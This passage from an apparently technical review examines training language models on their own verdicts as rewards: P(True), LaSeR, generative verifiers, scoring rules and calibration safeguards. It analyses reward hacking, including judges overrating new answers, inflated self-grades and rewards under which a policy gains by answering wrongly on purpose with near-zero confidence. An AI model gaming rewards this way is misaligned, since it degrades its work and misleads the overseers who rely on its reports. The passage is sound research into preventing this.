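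How long training stays useful also depends on the model. When trained on majority votes, Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, while a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept more than 80 percent of its rewards correct throughout. He et al. propose using the step at which a model collapses to predict how much it would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning. They say this test takes little compute and requires no known answers. But they detect the collapse by comparing the rewards with known answers, and without those a developer would see only a rising reward.

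### What carries over to P(True)

He and colleagues leave general self-rewarding methods out of their analysis, so their results should be applied to P(True) with care. Training with P(True) would still pull the model towards whatever the reward favors, because that effect follows from the training objective and holds for any reward. The warning about rising rewards also applies. Training on small datasets may be stable with P(True) too, if the stability depends on how much the weights move, but the tests used only majority voting.

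The result that training converges to the initial majority answer doesn't apply here, because a verdict can favor the less common answer, as it did in the earlier example with two answers.

Voting also creates feedback, since an answer that becomes more frequent is more certain to win again. P(True) from a frozen judge avoids this because it depends only on the question and the answer, unless the prompt also includes brainstormed answers. If those are sampled from the current policy, an answer that becomes more common also appears more often in the prompt, which could bring back some of the feedback.

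P(True) may be easier to exploit than voting in one respect. A wrong answer that the judge rates as probably true can get the highest reward in its group the first time it appears, whereas voting gives a strange wrong answer no reward until it is the most common one.

The collapses into short or repetitive text come from formulas that multiply or average over the tokens of the response. P(True) comes from a single label after the response ends, so it has no built-in preference for short or repetitive text. The judge could still have learned to favor longer or more polished answers.

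Intuitor normally uses self-certainty only to decide which sampled responses to reinforce. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* also reports that when self-certainty was used as the loss function, accuracy rose at first and then training collapsed. Direct optimization makes the model's distributions more peaked on whatever it writes, which is an easier way to gain certainty than reasoning better. The counterpart for P(True) would be to keep the verdict part of the gradient, which the program leaves out when a current judge sets the reward.

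### Whether only the scale shifts

If training changed only the scale of the verdicts, they would be easy to correct. Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested a model that had been through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model imitates human preferences. Its probabilities were badly calibrated. Dividing the logits by the same temperature, 2.5, largely fixed this on three evaluations, so the correction wasn't just a good fit to one set of questions.

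With two labels and a logit gap of $\Delta$, the repaired probability is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/2.5}}$$

A gap of 2.5 gives 0.92 before the repair and 0.73 after it. The repair doesn't change the order of the scores, so it works only if training has left the ranking intact.

That model had trained on human preferences and not on its own verdicts, and the difference matters. A temperature above 1 moves every P(True) towards 0.5, which corrects probabilities that are too extreme in both directions. Grade inflation moves every verdict up. Suppose training adds 2 to the logit gap of each answer:

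| | Before training | After training | Temperature 2.5 | Subtracting 2 from the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Wrong answer | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.27 |

Temperature scaling leaves the wrong answer's score above 0.5, because dividing the gap by a positive temperature doesn't change its sign. Subtracting a constant from the gaps restores both verdicts. But if training adds 1 to the correct answer's gap and 3 to the wrong answer's, both gaps become 2, and no recalibration of the scores can separate them.

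Even a pure shift can harm training while it lasts. If training adds 5 to both gaps in the table instead of 2, the verdicts become 0.998 and 0.982. The difference the policy uses to learn which answer is better falls from 0.46 to about 0.015. Group-relative methods that divide by the standard deviation of the rewards would magnify this difference, along with any noise, while methods that don't divide this way would learn very slowly.

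Kadavath and colleagues caution that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't repair. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tested a deliberately harmful reward that encouraged sycophancy, which is agreeing with users even when they are wrong. The training rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers, penalised it for contradicting them, and gave a bonus for confident language. Sahoo compared the trained model with the original and with a copy fine-tuned on correct trivia answers. The comparison used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from five subjects, and Sahoo measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its preferred option among A to D.

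| Model | ECE on all questions | Accuracy | ECE after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.097 | 55.6% | 0.060 |
| Fine-tuned on correct answers | 0.099 | 53.9% | 0.037 |
| Trained to be sycophantic | 0.103 | 54.9% | 0.042 |

Despite the paper's title, calibration did not collapse. The increase of 0.006 over the original model was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). The training may have been too weak. Before training, Qwen3-8B corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts, and Sahoo suggests that this resistance limited the effect.

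The last column comes from a more flexible repair than temperature. Sahoo fitted a matrix and a set of offsets to the logarithms of the four option probabilities on 200 questions and tested them on the other 800. After this repair, the sycophantic model had 0.042 and the model tuned on correct answers had 0.037. Sahoo argues that the difference shows damage that recalibration can't remove. But the original model had 0.060, so by the same reasoning it would be the most damaged of the three. The repair can also change which option ranks first, and it raised accuracy by 1.5 to 3.0 points, so it can't show that only the scale had shifted. The study didn't reward the model's verdicts or measure P(True), so it neither contradicts the temperature result nor extends it to self-evaluation.

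Some evidence suggests that scores can rise while ranking improves. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, both Intuitor and training on known answers raised self-certainty on the 500 problems of MATH500. The researchers compared the scores of correct and wrong responses with a Mann–Whitney test, whose statistic is AUROC times the number of pairs. Intuitor's model separated the two groups best, even though its scores were higher overall. However, each model scored its own responses, and the test pooled responses to different problems, so better separation doesn't establish better ranking of answers to the same question.

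*J-Zero* (2026) trains a solver and a judge together, and tested the judge after each round on a fixed set, RM-Bench, which contains better and worse responses. Average accuracy rose from 92.61 to 93.95 percent. On the hardest pairs it rose from 85.08 to 89.85 percent, while on the easiest it fell from 97.40 to 96.66. So a judge that changes along with the policy doesn't have to get worse at ranking. But J-Zero deliberately adapts its judge to the solver's latest answers, and a judge that changes only as a side effect of training the policy might not improve in the same way.

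### The missing measurement

A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that measured P(True) on a fixed set of answers before and after training on a self-evaluation reward. Agnihotri and Kapoor say no earlier work had measured whether a reward stays calibrated as the policy's own answers change, and their judge was a separate frozen model. Studies that add a calibration reward, such as *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026), train the verdicts directly, which is a different intervention. There is good evidence that training can produce answers that P(True) overrates, but it is unknown whether training also shifts the verdicts on old answers or worsens their ranking.

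The experiment wouldn't be difficult. A developer could save eight answers to each of 500 questions with known solutions, and read P(True) for all 4,000 answers at every checkpoint. Only questions with both correct and wrong answers could be used to measure the ranking. The developer could then fit a slope and an offset to the logit gaps on half of the questions, and test them on the other half, to see how much of any damage was a change of scale.

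The experiment would need at least three runs from the same starting model: one rewarded by a frozen judge, one by the current model with the verdict tokens left out of the update, and one by known answers. The third is needed because ordinary training can also shift confidence, as it did for self-certainty in the Intuitor study. If P(True) rose equally in all three runs, self-evaluation wouldn't be the cause. The frozen judge's verdicts on the saved answers can't change, so in the first run the developer would also have to collect verdicts from the trained policy.

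## Training the verdicts against known answers

If developers have labels from an outside source showing whether some answers are correct, they can train the judge to predict those labels and then use its verdicts on unlabeled answers. Self-knowledge tuning, described earlier, is one example.

### What a label adds

A reward computed only from a model's samples, token probabilities and verdicts can't distinguish a fact from a mistake the model makes consistently. Suppose a model names James Monroe as the third president in every sample and judges that answer to be true. If Monroe really had been the third president and the model had exactly the same weights, its samples, probabilities and verdicts would be the same. The reward would also be the same, whether it used votes, entropy, self-certainty or P(True), and so would the trained model, even though training would have reinforced a fact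 instead of a mistake. Only something that differs between the two cases, such as a label, can separate them.

The argument covers only errors that the model's own check also misses, so it doesn't conflict with the Countdown results, where models improved by training on their own verdicts. An equation such as 3 × 4 + 5 = 18 is false in every possible world, and a model can check its own wrong expression and reject it, even if it makes the same mistake in most of its samples. The check probably misses most consistent errors about names and dates, because it relies on the same memory as the answer, but it may miss few in arithmetic.

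Even on Countdown, labels did some work behind the scenes, because the researchers needed known answers to tell which prompts made the judge reliable.

### Scoring rules that favor honest probabilities

To train a judge on labels, a developer needs a penalty $S(c,y)$ for giving the probability $c$ when the outcome turns out to be $y$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is correct with probability $p$, the expected penalty is

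$$p\,S(c,1)+(1-p)\,S(c,0)$$

A scoring rule is proper if, for every $p$, this is lowest when $c=p$. It is strictly proper if no other $c$ does as well. The Brier score is strictly proper because its expected penalty is $(c-p)^2+p(1-p)$, and only the first part depends on $c$. Log loss, which is $-\log c$ for a correct answer and $-\log(1-c)$ for a wrong one, is also strictly proper. The plain distance between $c$ and the outcome isn't, as an answer with a 70 percent chance of being correct shows:

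| Probability given | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | Infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under the last rule, a judge that is 70 percent sure does best by claiming certainty.

A proper rule also rewards the judge for ranking answers well. The judge doesn't have access to $p$, so it minimizes its penalty by giving each answer the fraction correct among the answers it can't distinguish from that one. The more finely it can distinguish answers, the lower that penalty. The difficulty score from the earlier example, which gave every answer to a question the same value, had a Brier score of 0.09. A judge that could also separate right from wrong answers to the same question would have a lower Brier score.

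### Generative verifiers

The most direct method trains a language model to write "Yes" or "No" after an answer. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, gave the model a problem $x$, a solution $y$ and the question $I$, "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?". They minimised

$$-\log p_\theta(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,I)\ \text{ for correct solutions},\qquad -\log p_\theta(\text{No}\mid x,y,I)\ \text{ for wrong ones}$$

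This is the usual next-token log loss, applied to the verdict. Best-of-n then uses the probability of "Yes" as its score. Training also moves probability away from stray tokens such as line breaks, so it matters less whether the program divides that score by the combined probability of the two verdicts.

The verifier was trained on equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, which affects the scale of its scores. When the evidence is neutral, 0.5 is the right score for a balanced set, but if 73 percent of the answers are correct, the score should be 0.73. Correcting for this doesn't change which answer scores highest, so best-of-n can skip it, but a system that abstains when the score falls below a threshold needs it.

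In a second version, the verifier writes out a check of the solution before giving its verdict. To get training examples, Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro write checks of solutions while also seeing another solution that had reached the right answer, and they kept only the checks that ended in the right verdict. Filtering alone wasn't enough, because a worthless check still has a 50 percent chance of ending in the right verdict. At test time, the verifier writes 32 checks of each solution, and the program averages the probability of "Yes" over them, as in the averaging over chains of reasoning described earlier, but with a judge trained for the task.

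One example shows what the written check can catch. In a problem from GSM8K, two streaming services cost $10 a month each, with 20 percent off for taking both. The solution overlooked the word "each" and priced the pair at $8 instead of $16. An ordinary classifier, trained on the same labels to output a number, gave this solution 0.999. The verifier that wrote checks gave it 0.0015. (The authors picked the example, so it shows the best case.)

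On GSM8K, with Gemini 1.0 Pro writing the solutions and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model checking them, best-of-n raised accuracy from 73 to 93.4 percent. The same verifier, trained only on grade-school problems, also raised accuracy on the harder MATH problems from 28 to 44.6 percent. On two string-manipulation tasks, a smaller verifier raised average accuracy from 5 to 45.3 percent. The trained verifier beat every baseline: the classifier, a verifier trained with DPO, majority voting, and Gemini 1.0 Pro prompted to judge without any training, even though Gemini was more capable than the Gemma models.

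Much of the gain over no verifier comes from the labels, and the classifier has those too. These are results on mathematics questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, again after training only on grade-school problems:

| Subject | One sample | Best-of-32, classifier | Best-of-32, written checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
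| College mathematics | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

Verdicts with written checks scored 0.5 to 3.5 points higher than the classifier. Without the checks, reading "Yes" directly did about as well as the classifier or slightly better, so there is little evidence that reading correctness from the word "Yes" works better than reading it from a plain number.

The checks also take a lot of compute. On MATH, the verifier matched the classifier's accuracy with about 5 solutions instead of 32, or 6.4 times fewer. But checking each of those 5 solutions 32 times requires 160 written checks, while the classifier reads 32 solutions once each and writes nothing. Fewer checks would often be enough, since two already beat a single check written without random sampling.

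### LaSeR, a score from one extra token

A generative verifier needs a separate prompt for each answer. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LaSeR*, train the policy to leave its verdict at the end of the answer instead. When the answer is complete, the program reads the log-probability of one fixed token $z$ as the next token and computes

$$r_s=\beta_v\big(\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x,y)-c_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

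Here $c_{\text{ref}}$ is the average log-probability before training of $z$, a token the model otherwise never uses, and $\beta_v$ sets the scale. For Qwen2.5-7B, $c_{\text{ref}}$ is −23 and $\beta_v$ is 0.1, so a log-probability of −23 gives a score of 0 and −13 gives a score of 1. Even at a score of 1, the probability of $z$ is only about two in a million, so training the model to score answers this way hardly disturbs what it writes, whereas training "Yes" towards a probability of 1 in the same position would disturb it.

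The formula comes from the same rearranged solution as DPO. Yang and colleagues drop its last term, $\beta\log Z$, because they take $Z$ to be close to 1. This holds only if the token's starting probability times $e^{1/\beta_v}$ is small, and with their settings $e^{1/\beta_v}$ is $e^{10}$. For an unused token with probability $e^{-23}$, the product is about 0.000002. For an ordinary word, the starting probability can be near $e^{-9}$, which makes the product about 2.7, too large to ignore. At this value of $\beta_v$, the derivation therefore needs an unused token.

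During training, a rule-based checker supplies the true result $r_v$, which is 1 or 0, and the loss includes a small multiple of

$$(r_s-r_v)^2$$

This is the Brier score with $r_s$ as the probability, so in principle the best value of $r_s$ is the probability that the answer is correct. In practice, the method weights correct and wrong answers so that the two groups count equally in each batch. If 80 percent of a batch is correct, an answer with an 80 percent chance of being correct should get a score of 0.5. The weighting doesn't change the order of answers within the batch, but a developer who wants a probability has to undo its effect.

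Reading the score takes one extra token per answer and nothing extra during training. Yang and colleagues measured its accuracy with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the judge's accuracy on correct answers and on wrong ones. The comparison models were trained on correctness alone and judged their answers when prompted. The figures are averages over mathematics tests.

| Starting model | F1, correctness only | F1, LaSeR | F1, 72B reward model judging LaSeR's answers | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, LaSeR |
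|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B | 51.0 | 72.5 | 77.9 | 30.8 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.2 | 79.6 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 42.7 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 38.8 | 77.6 | 76.8 | 45.0 | 45.5 |

The two 7-billion-parameter models judged their own answers about as well as a reward model ten times their size did. Training on correctness alone did not work as well, and it lowered Open-Reasoner-Zero's F1 from 43.3 to 38.8.

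A high F1 doesn't show that a score ranks answers to the same question well, though. The difficulty score is the same for every answer to a question, yet it would get an F1 of 90 with a threshold of 0.5, because it would accept nine tenths of the correct answers and reject nine tenths of the wrong ones. Weighting votes by the LaSeR score improved on plain majority voting, which is better evidence because a score that was constant within each question couldn't change the vote.

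The method worked less well outside mathematics. On general reasoning questions, F1 during training was only 65 to 70 percent, and using the score as part of the reward lowered performance. The labels for these questions came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, so some were probably wrong, and a judge trained on wrong labels learns their errors too.

### Rewarding a sampled verdict

Log loss and squared error are computed from the model's probability, but reinforcement learning usually has only a sampled verdict to reward. The obvious reward, 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, makes the probabilities inaccurate. If an answer has a 60 percent chance of being correct, "True" gets an average reward of 0.6 and "False" gets 0.4, so training pushes P(True) to 1 rather than 0.6.

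Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, avoid this by subtracting the probability that the model gave to the sampled verdict. Let $p_k$ be the probability of option $k$, and let $d_k$ be 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. The reward for sampling option $k$ is $d_k-p_k$, and the program treats it as a plain number. The average update is then

$$\sum_k p_k\,(d_k-p_k)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_k=\sum_k(d_k-p_k)\,\nabla_\theta\,p_k=-\nabla_\theta\,\tfrac12\sum_k(p_k-d_k)^2$$

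The first step uses $p_k\nabla\log p_k=\nabla p_k$. The right-hand side is the direction that lowers half the Brier score, summed over the options. Suppose P(True) is 0.8 for an answer that is correct 60 percent of the time. Sampling "True" gives an average reward of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and sampling "False" gives 0.4 − 0.2 = +0.2. Training lowers P(True) until both averages reach zero, at 0.6.

This result holds only if the program does not differentiate the reward. If it did, the extra term would pull every probability towards 0.5, and an answer that is correct 90 percent of the time would end up with a P(True) of 0.7.

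SanSi is a model that picks from a list of options without writing any text. It applies the same layers up to eight times before giving its probabilities. After 200 steps of ordinary supervised training, Gan and colleagues switched one version to the sampled reward and kept training the other on log loss plus the Brier score. Accuracy was about the same, 71.7 against 72.0 percent. The version trained on the sampled reward had a lower ECE, 0.076 against 0.093, but was slightly worse at lowering its confidence when the researchers removed the key evidence from a question.

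The choice of scoring rule also seems to matter less than the data. Fitting a single temperature on labelled development questions brought ECE below 0.03 for four models trained with different recipes. A proper scoring rule gives no guarantee about questions unlike the labelled ones. Before temperature fitting, SanSi's ECE was 0.048 on new questions from its training sources and 0.149 on harder or reworded versions of the training tasks.

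### When a wrong answer pays

The methods so far train the verdict on answers that already exist. A developer can also reward the policy for an answer and a stated confidence together, but this creates a new way to exploit the reward. The policy can learn to write wrong answers with a stated confidence near zero, which earns the reward for good calibration.

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) identifies which rewards allow this. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a correct answer with confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. For a question that the policy would get right 30 percent of the time, the table compares an honest attempt at a stated confidence of 0.3 with a deliberately wrong answer at a confidence near 0.

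| Reward | $f(c)$ | $g(c)$ | Honest attempt | Deliberately wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | $1$ | $0$ | 0.30 | 0 |
| Correctness and Brier | $1-(1-c)^2$ | $-c^2$ | 0.09 | 0 |
| Correctness and double Brier | $1-2(1-c)^2$ | $-2c^2$ | −0.12 | 0 |
| Correctness and log score | $1+\ln c$ | $\ln(1-c)$ | −0.31 | 0 |
| Brier only | $-(1-c)^2$ | $-c^2$ | −0.21 | 0 |

Under the last three rewards, the policy can score higher by deliberately answering wrongly. With double Brier, this is true for every question it would otherwise get right less than half the time, and with the log score the cutoff is about 65 percent. All three rewards are proper, meaning that honest confidence is optimal once the policy has chosen its answer, but a proper reward can still favor wrong answers when it also trains the choice of answer.

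Tan and colleagues prove a condition for safety. The reward must be proper, with $f$, the reward for a correct answer, never falling and $g$, the reward for a wrong answer, never rising as confidence grows. A correct answer must also earn at least as much reward as a wrong one even at zero confidence, so $f(0) \ge g(0)$. The single Brier reward just passes, since $f(0)=g(0)=0$. Double Brier fails, since $f(0)=-1$ and $g(0)=0$. Rewarding correctness alone also passes, but gives no incentive to state confidence honestly.

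They report that this cheating arises on practical datasets when the reward permits it, and that rewards meeting the condition resist it. They count abstentions as wrong answers. For some users, an honest "I don't know" would be better than a guess with a 30 percent chance of being right, but a deliberately wrong answer never would be. The problem also disappears if the verdict's accuracy doesn't affect which answers training reinforces. In LaSeR, for example, the squared error is a separate loss on the verdict and not part of the reward for the answer.

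DeepSeek trained DeepSeekMath-V2, the 2025 model that He and colleagues cite, to honestly assess its own proofs, which a program can't check just by comparing final answers. The model writes a proof, then assesses it and gives it a grade. A separate verifier, which DeepSeek trained on proofs graded by experts, grades the same proof. The reward depends on both the verifier's grade and how closely the two grades agree, so the model earns more by admitting a flaw than by denying it.

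Suppose the proof has a weight of three quarters and agreement with the verifier has a weight of one quarter. A flawed proof then earns 0.25 if the policy grades it as flawed and 0 if the policy grades it as correct. A real attempt that succeeds 30 percent of the time earns 0.40 on average even if the policy always grades it as flawed, so the policy earns more by making a real attempt than by writing a flawed proof on purpose. But "honest" here means agreeing with the verifier, so if the verifier misses a gap in the proof, the policy gets the most reward by grading the proof as correct.

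### Keeping self-evaluation accurate during training

Feedback from a task can also stop verdicts from inflating while they serve as rewards. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation*, trained models to play text games. In the main game, the player explores a house and cooks a meal, and most actions score nothing. After each game, the model judged every action as useful or not, and those verdicts became extra rewards. A further reward compared the share of actions it had judged useful, $p_{\text{self}}$, with the share of the maximum score it had earned, $p_{\text{real}}$:

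$$r_C=2\,\text{clip}\big(1.2-2\,|p_{\text{real}}-p_{\text{self}}|,\,0,\,1\big)-1$$

A gap of up to 0.1 earns the full reward of 1, and a gap of 0.6 or more earns −1. Without this term, Llama-3-8B came to judge up to 60 percent of its actions useful but completed fewer tasks than the version trained with it. It particularly overused checking what it was carrying, which it judged useful 81 percent of the time. That check rose from 8.5 to 24.3 percent of its actions, compared with 14.3 percent when the term was included.

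Yao and colleagues also labelled 764 actions by hand and had each version of the model judge them:

| Training | Success in new games | Accuracy on the labelled actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2% | 67.3% |
| Game score only | 24.5% | 68.1% |
| Game score and own verdicts | 25.6% | 65.9% |
| Game score, own verdicts and $r_C$ | 28.9% | 72.3% |
| Game score and random verdicts | 19.0% | 64.2% |

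This comes close to the experiment missing from the previous section, since it measures verdicts on a fixed set before and after training on them. But the verdicts are written judgments of single actions, so the results don't show how the model would rank answers. When the model trained on its own verdicts without $r_C$, accuracy fell by 1.4 points, which is within the sampling error for 764 actions. The share of cases with usable verdicts also fell, from 80 to 68 percent. Training may have made the verdicts worse, but this test is too small to establish that.

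The term $r_C$ is not a proper scoring rule and can favor overconfidence when results are all or nothing. If a game ends in complete success with probability 0.7 and complete failure otherwise, judging 70 percent of the actions useful earns −0.16 on average, while judging all of them useful earns 0.40. The term still worked here, perhaps because partial scores are common in these games and the original bias was large.

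*Self-Evaluation Is Already There* applies a similar idea to open-ended requests, where the only available label is another model's opinion. The policy writes a response and predicts the scores from 0 to 9 that GPT-5.4 will give it on five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness. One phase of training rewards both the quality of the response and the accuracy of the prediction. The next phase replaces the predictions with GPT-5.4's actual scores and trains the policy only on those score tokens. The two phases alternate so that the policy keeps learning to predict scores for its latest responses.

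The method used 160 different examples, about 31 times fewer than the comparison method. On the Arena-Hard test, agreement with the judge rose from 0.517 to 0.609, where 1 is perfect agreement, while the comparison method reached 0.547. Response quality barely changed, going from 0.568 to 0.575. The small amount of data needed suggests that the model could already predict much of the judge's opinion, which is the paper's main claim.

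A model can agree with GPT-5.4 and still be wrong, although the gains persisted with two other judges. The reward could also encourage the kind of cheating that Tan and colleagues describe. With equal weights on the two terms, the untrained model's quality and agreement on Arena-Hard would add up to 1.09. A response that the judge scored as all zeros would earn 1.00 if the model predicted those zeros exactly. The small difference leaves little room for error in choosing the weights, though the reported quality scores show no sign of such cheating.

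### Which safeguard covers which failure

Training on verdicts can go wrong in the three ways distinguished earlier, and no single safeguard covers all of them without labels.

| Safeguard | Overrated new answers | Shifted verdicts on old answers | Worse ranking of old answers | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy of the policy as judge | Not prevented | Prevented | Prevented | None |
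| Separate frozen judge | Reduced if its errors differ from the policy's | Prevented | Prevented | Usually some, to train or test the judge |
| The model's grade kept out of the reward | No incentive to exploit the grade | Side effects remain | Side effects remain | Yes, if correctness is the reward |
| Verdict tokens left out of the update | Not prevented | Direct pressure removed | Direct pressure removed | None |
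| Fresh labels on the newest answers | Corrected as training goes on | Corrected where the labels apply | Corrected if questions have both right and wrong answers | Yes, repeatedly |

The first two rows describe the judge that sets the reward. Even if that judge is frozen, the policy's own verdicts can drift, which matters if the policy will later judge its own answers.

How much a separate judge helps depends on how well it ranks answers. Gan and colleagues used a frozen SanSi as the only reward for a 1.7-billion-parameter model answering questions that require combining facts from several articles. When SanSi made eight passes through its layers, the model's share of correct answers rose from 37.0 to 52.1 percent. When SanSi made one pass, the share stayed at 37.5 percent and the answers became twice as long. Early in training, SanSi's AUROC was 0.78 with one pass and 0.90 with eight, so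 a judge can rank answers far better than chance and still fail to improve the model it rewards. The experiment used only one dataset and one policy, and SanSi had already been trained on labelled decisions from other sources.

Keeping the grade out of the reward removes the incentive to inflate it. But when Africa and Ting did this, they rewarded measured accuracy, which requires a known answer for every training question. A developer who has those answers no longer needs the verdicts as a reward, though they can still be useful for selecting answers later.

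Fresh labels are the only safeguard in the table that keeps up with the policy as it changes during training. LaSeR gets them from an automatic checker at every step. If people have to supply the labels, a small sample can still be enough to detect overrating. With 200 newly labelled answers, the measured accuracy is typically off by about 0.035, so an average verdict that was 0.15 too high would be noticeable. Improving the ranking requires more labels, because each question then needs several labelled answers.

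Where no labels exist, a developer can still freeze the judge, choose one from another model family and leave verdict tokens out of the update. These steps limit changes in the judge, but they don't reveal how many wrong answers it accepts as the policy changes, or which errors it shares with the policy. Training the judge on labelled questions from a neighboring field may help. Zhang and colleagues found that verifiers trained on grade-school mathematics were also effective on competition problems, but they could confirm this only because those problems had known answers too.
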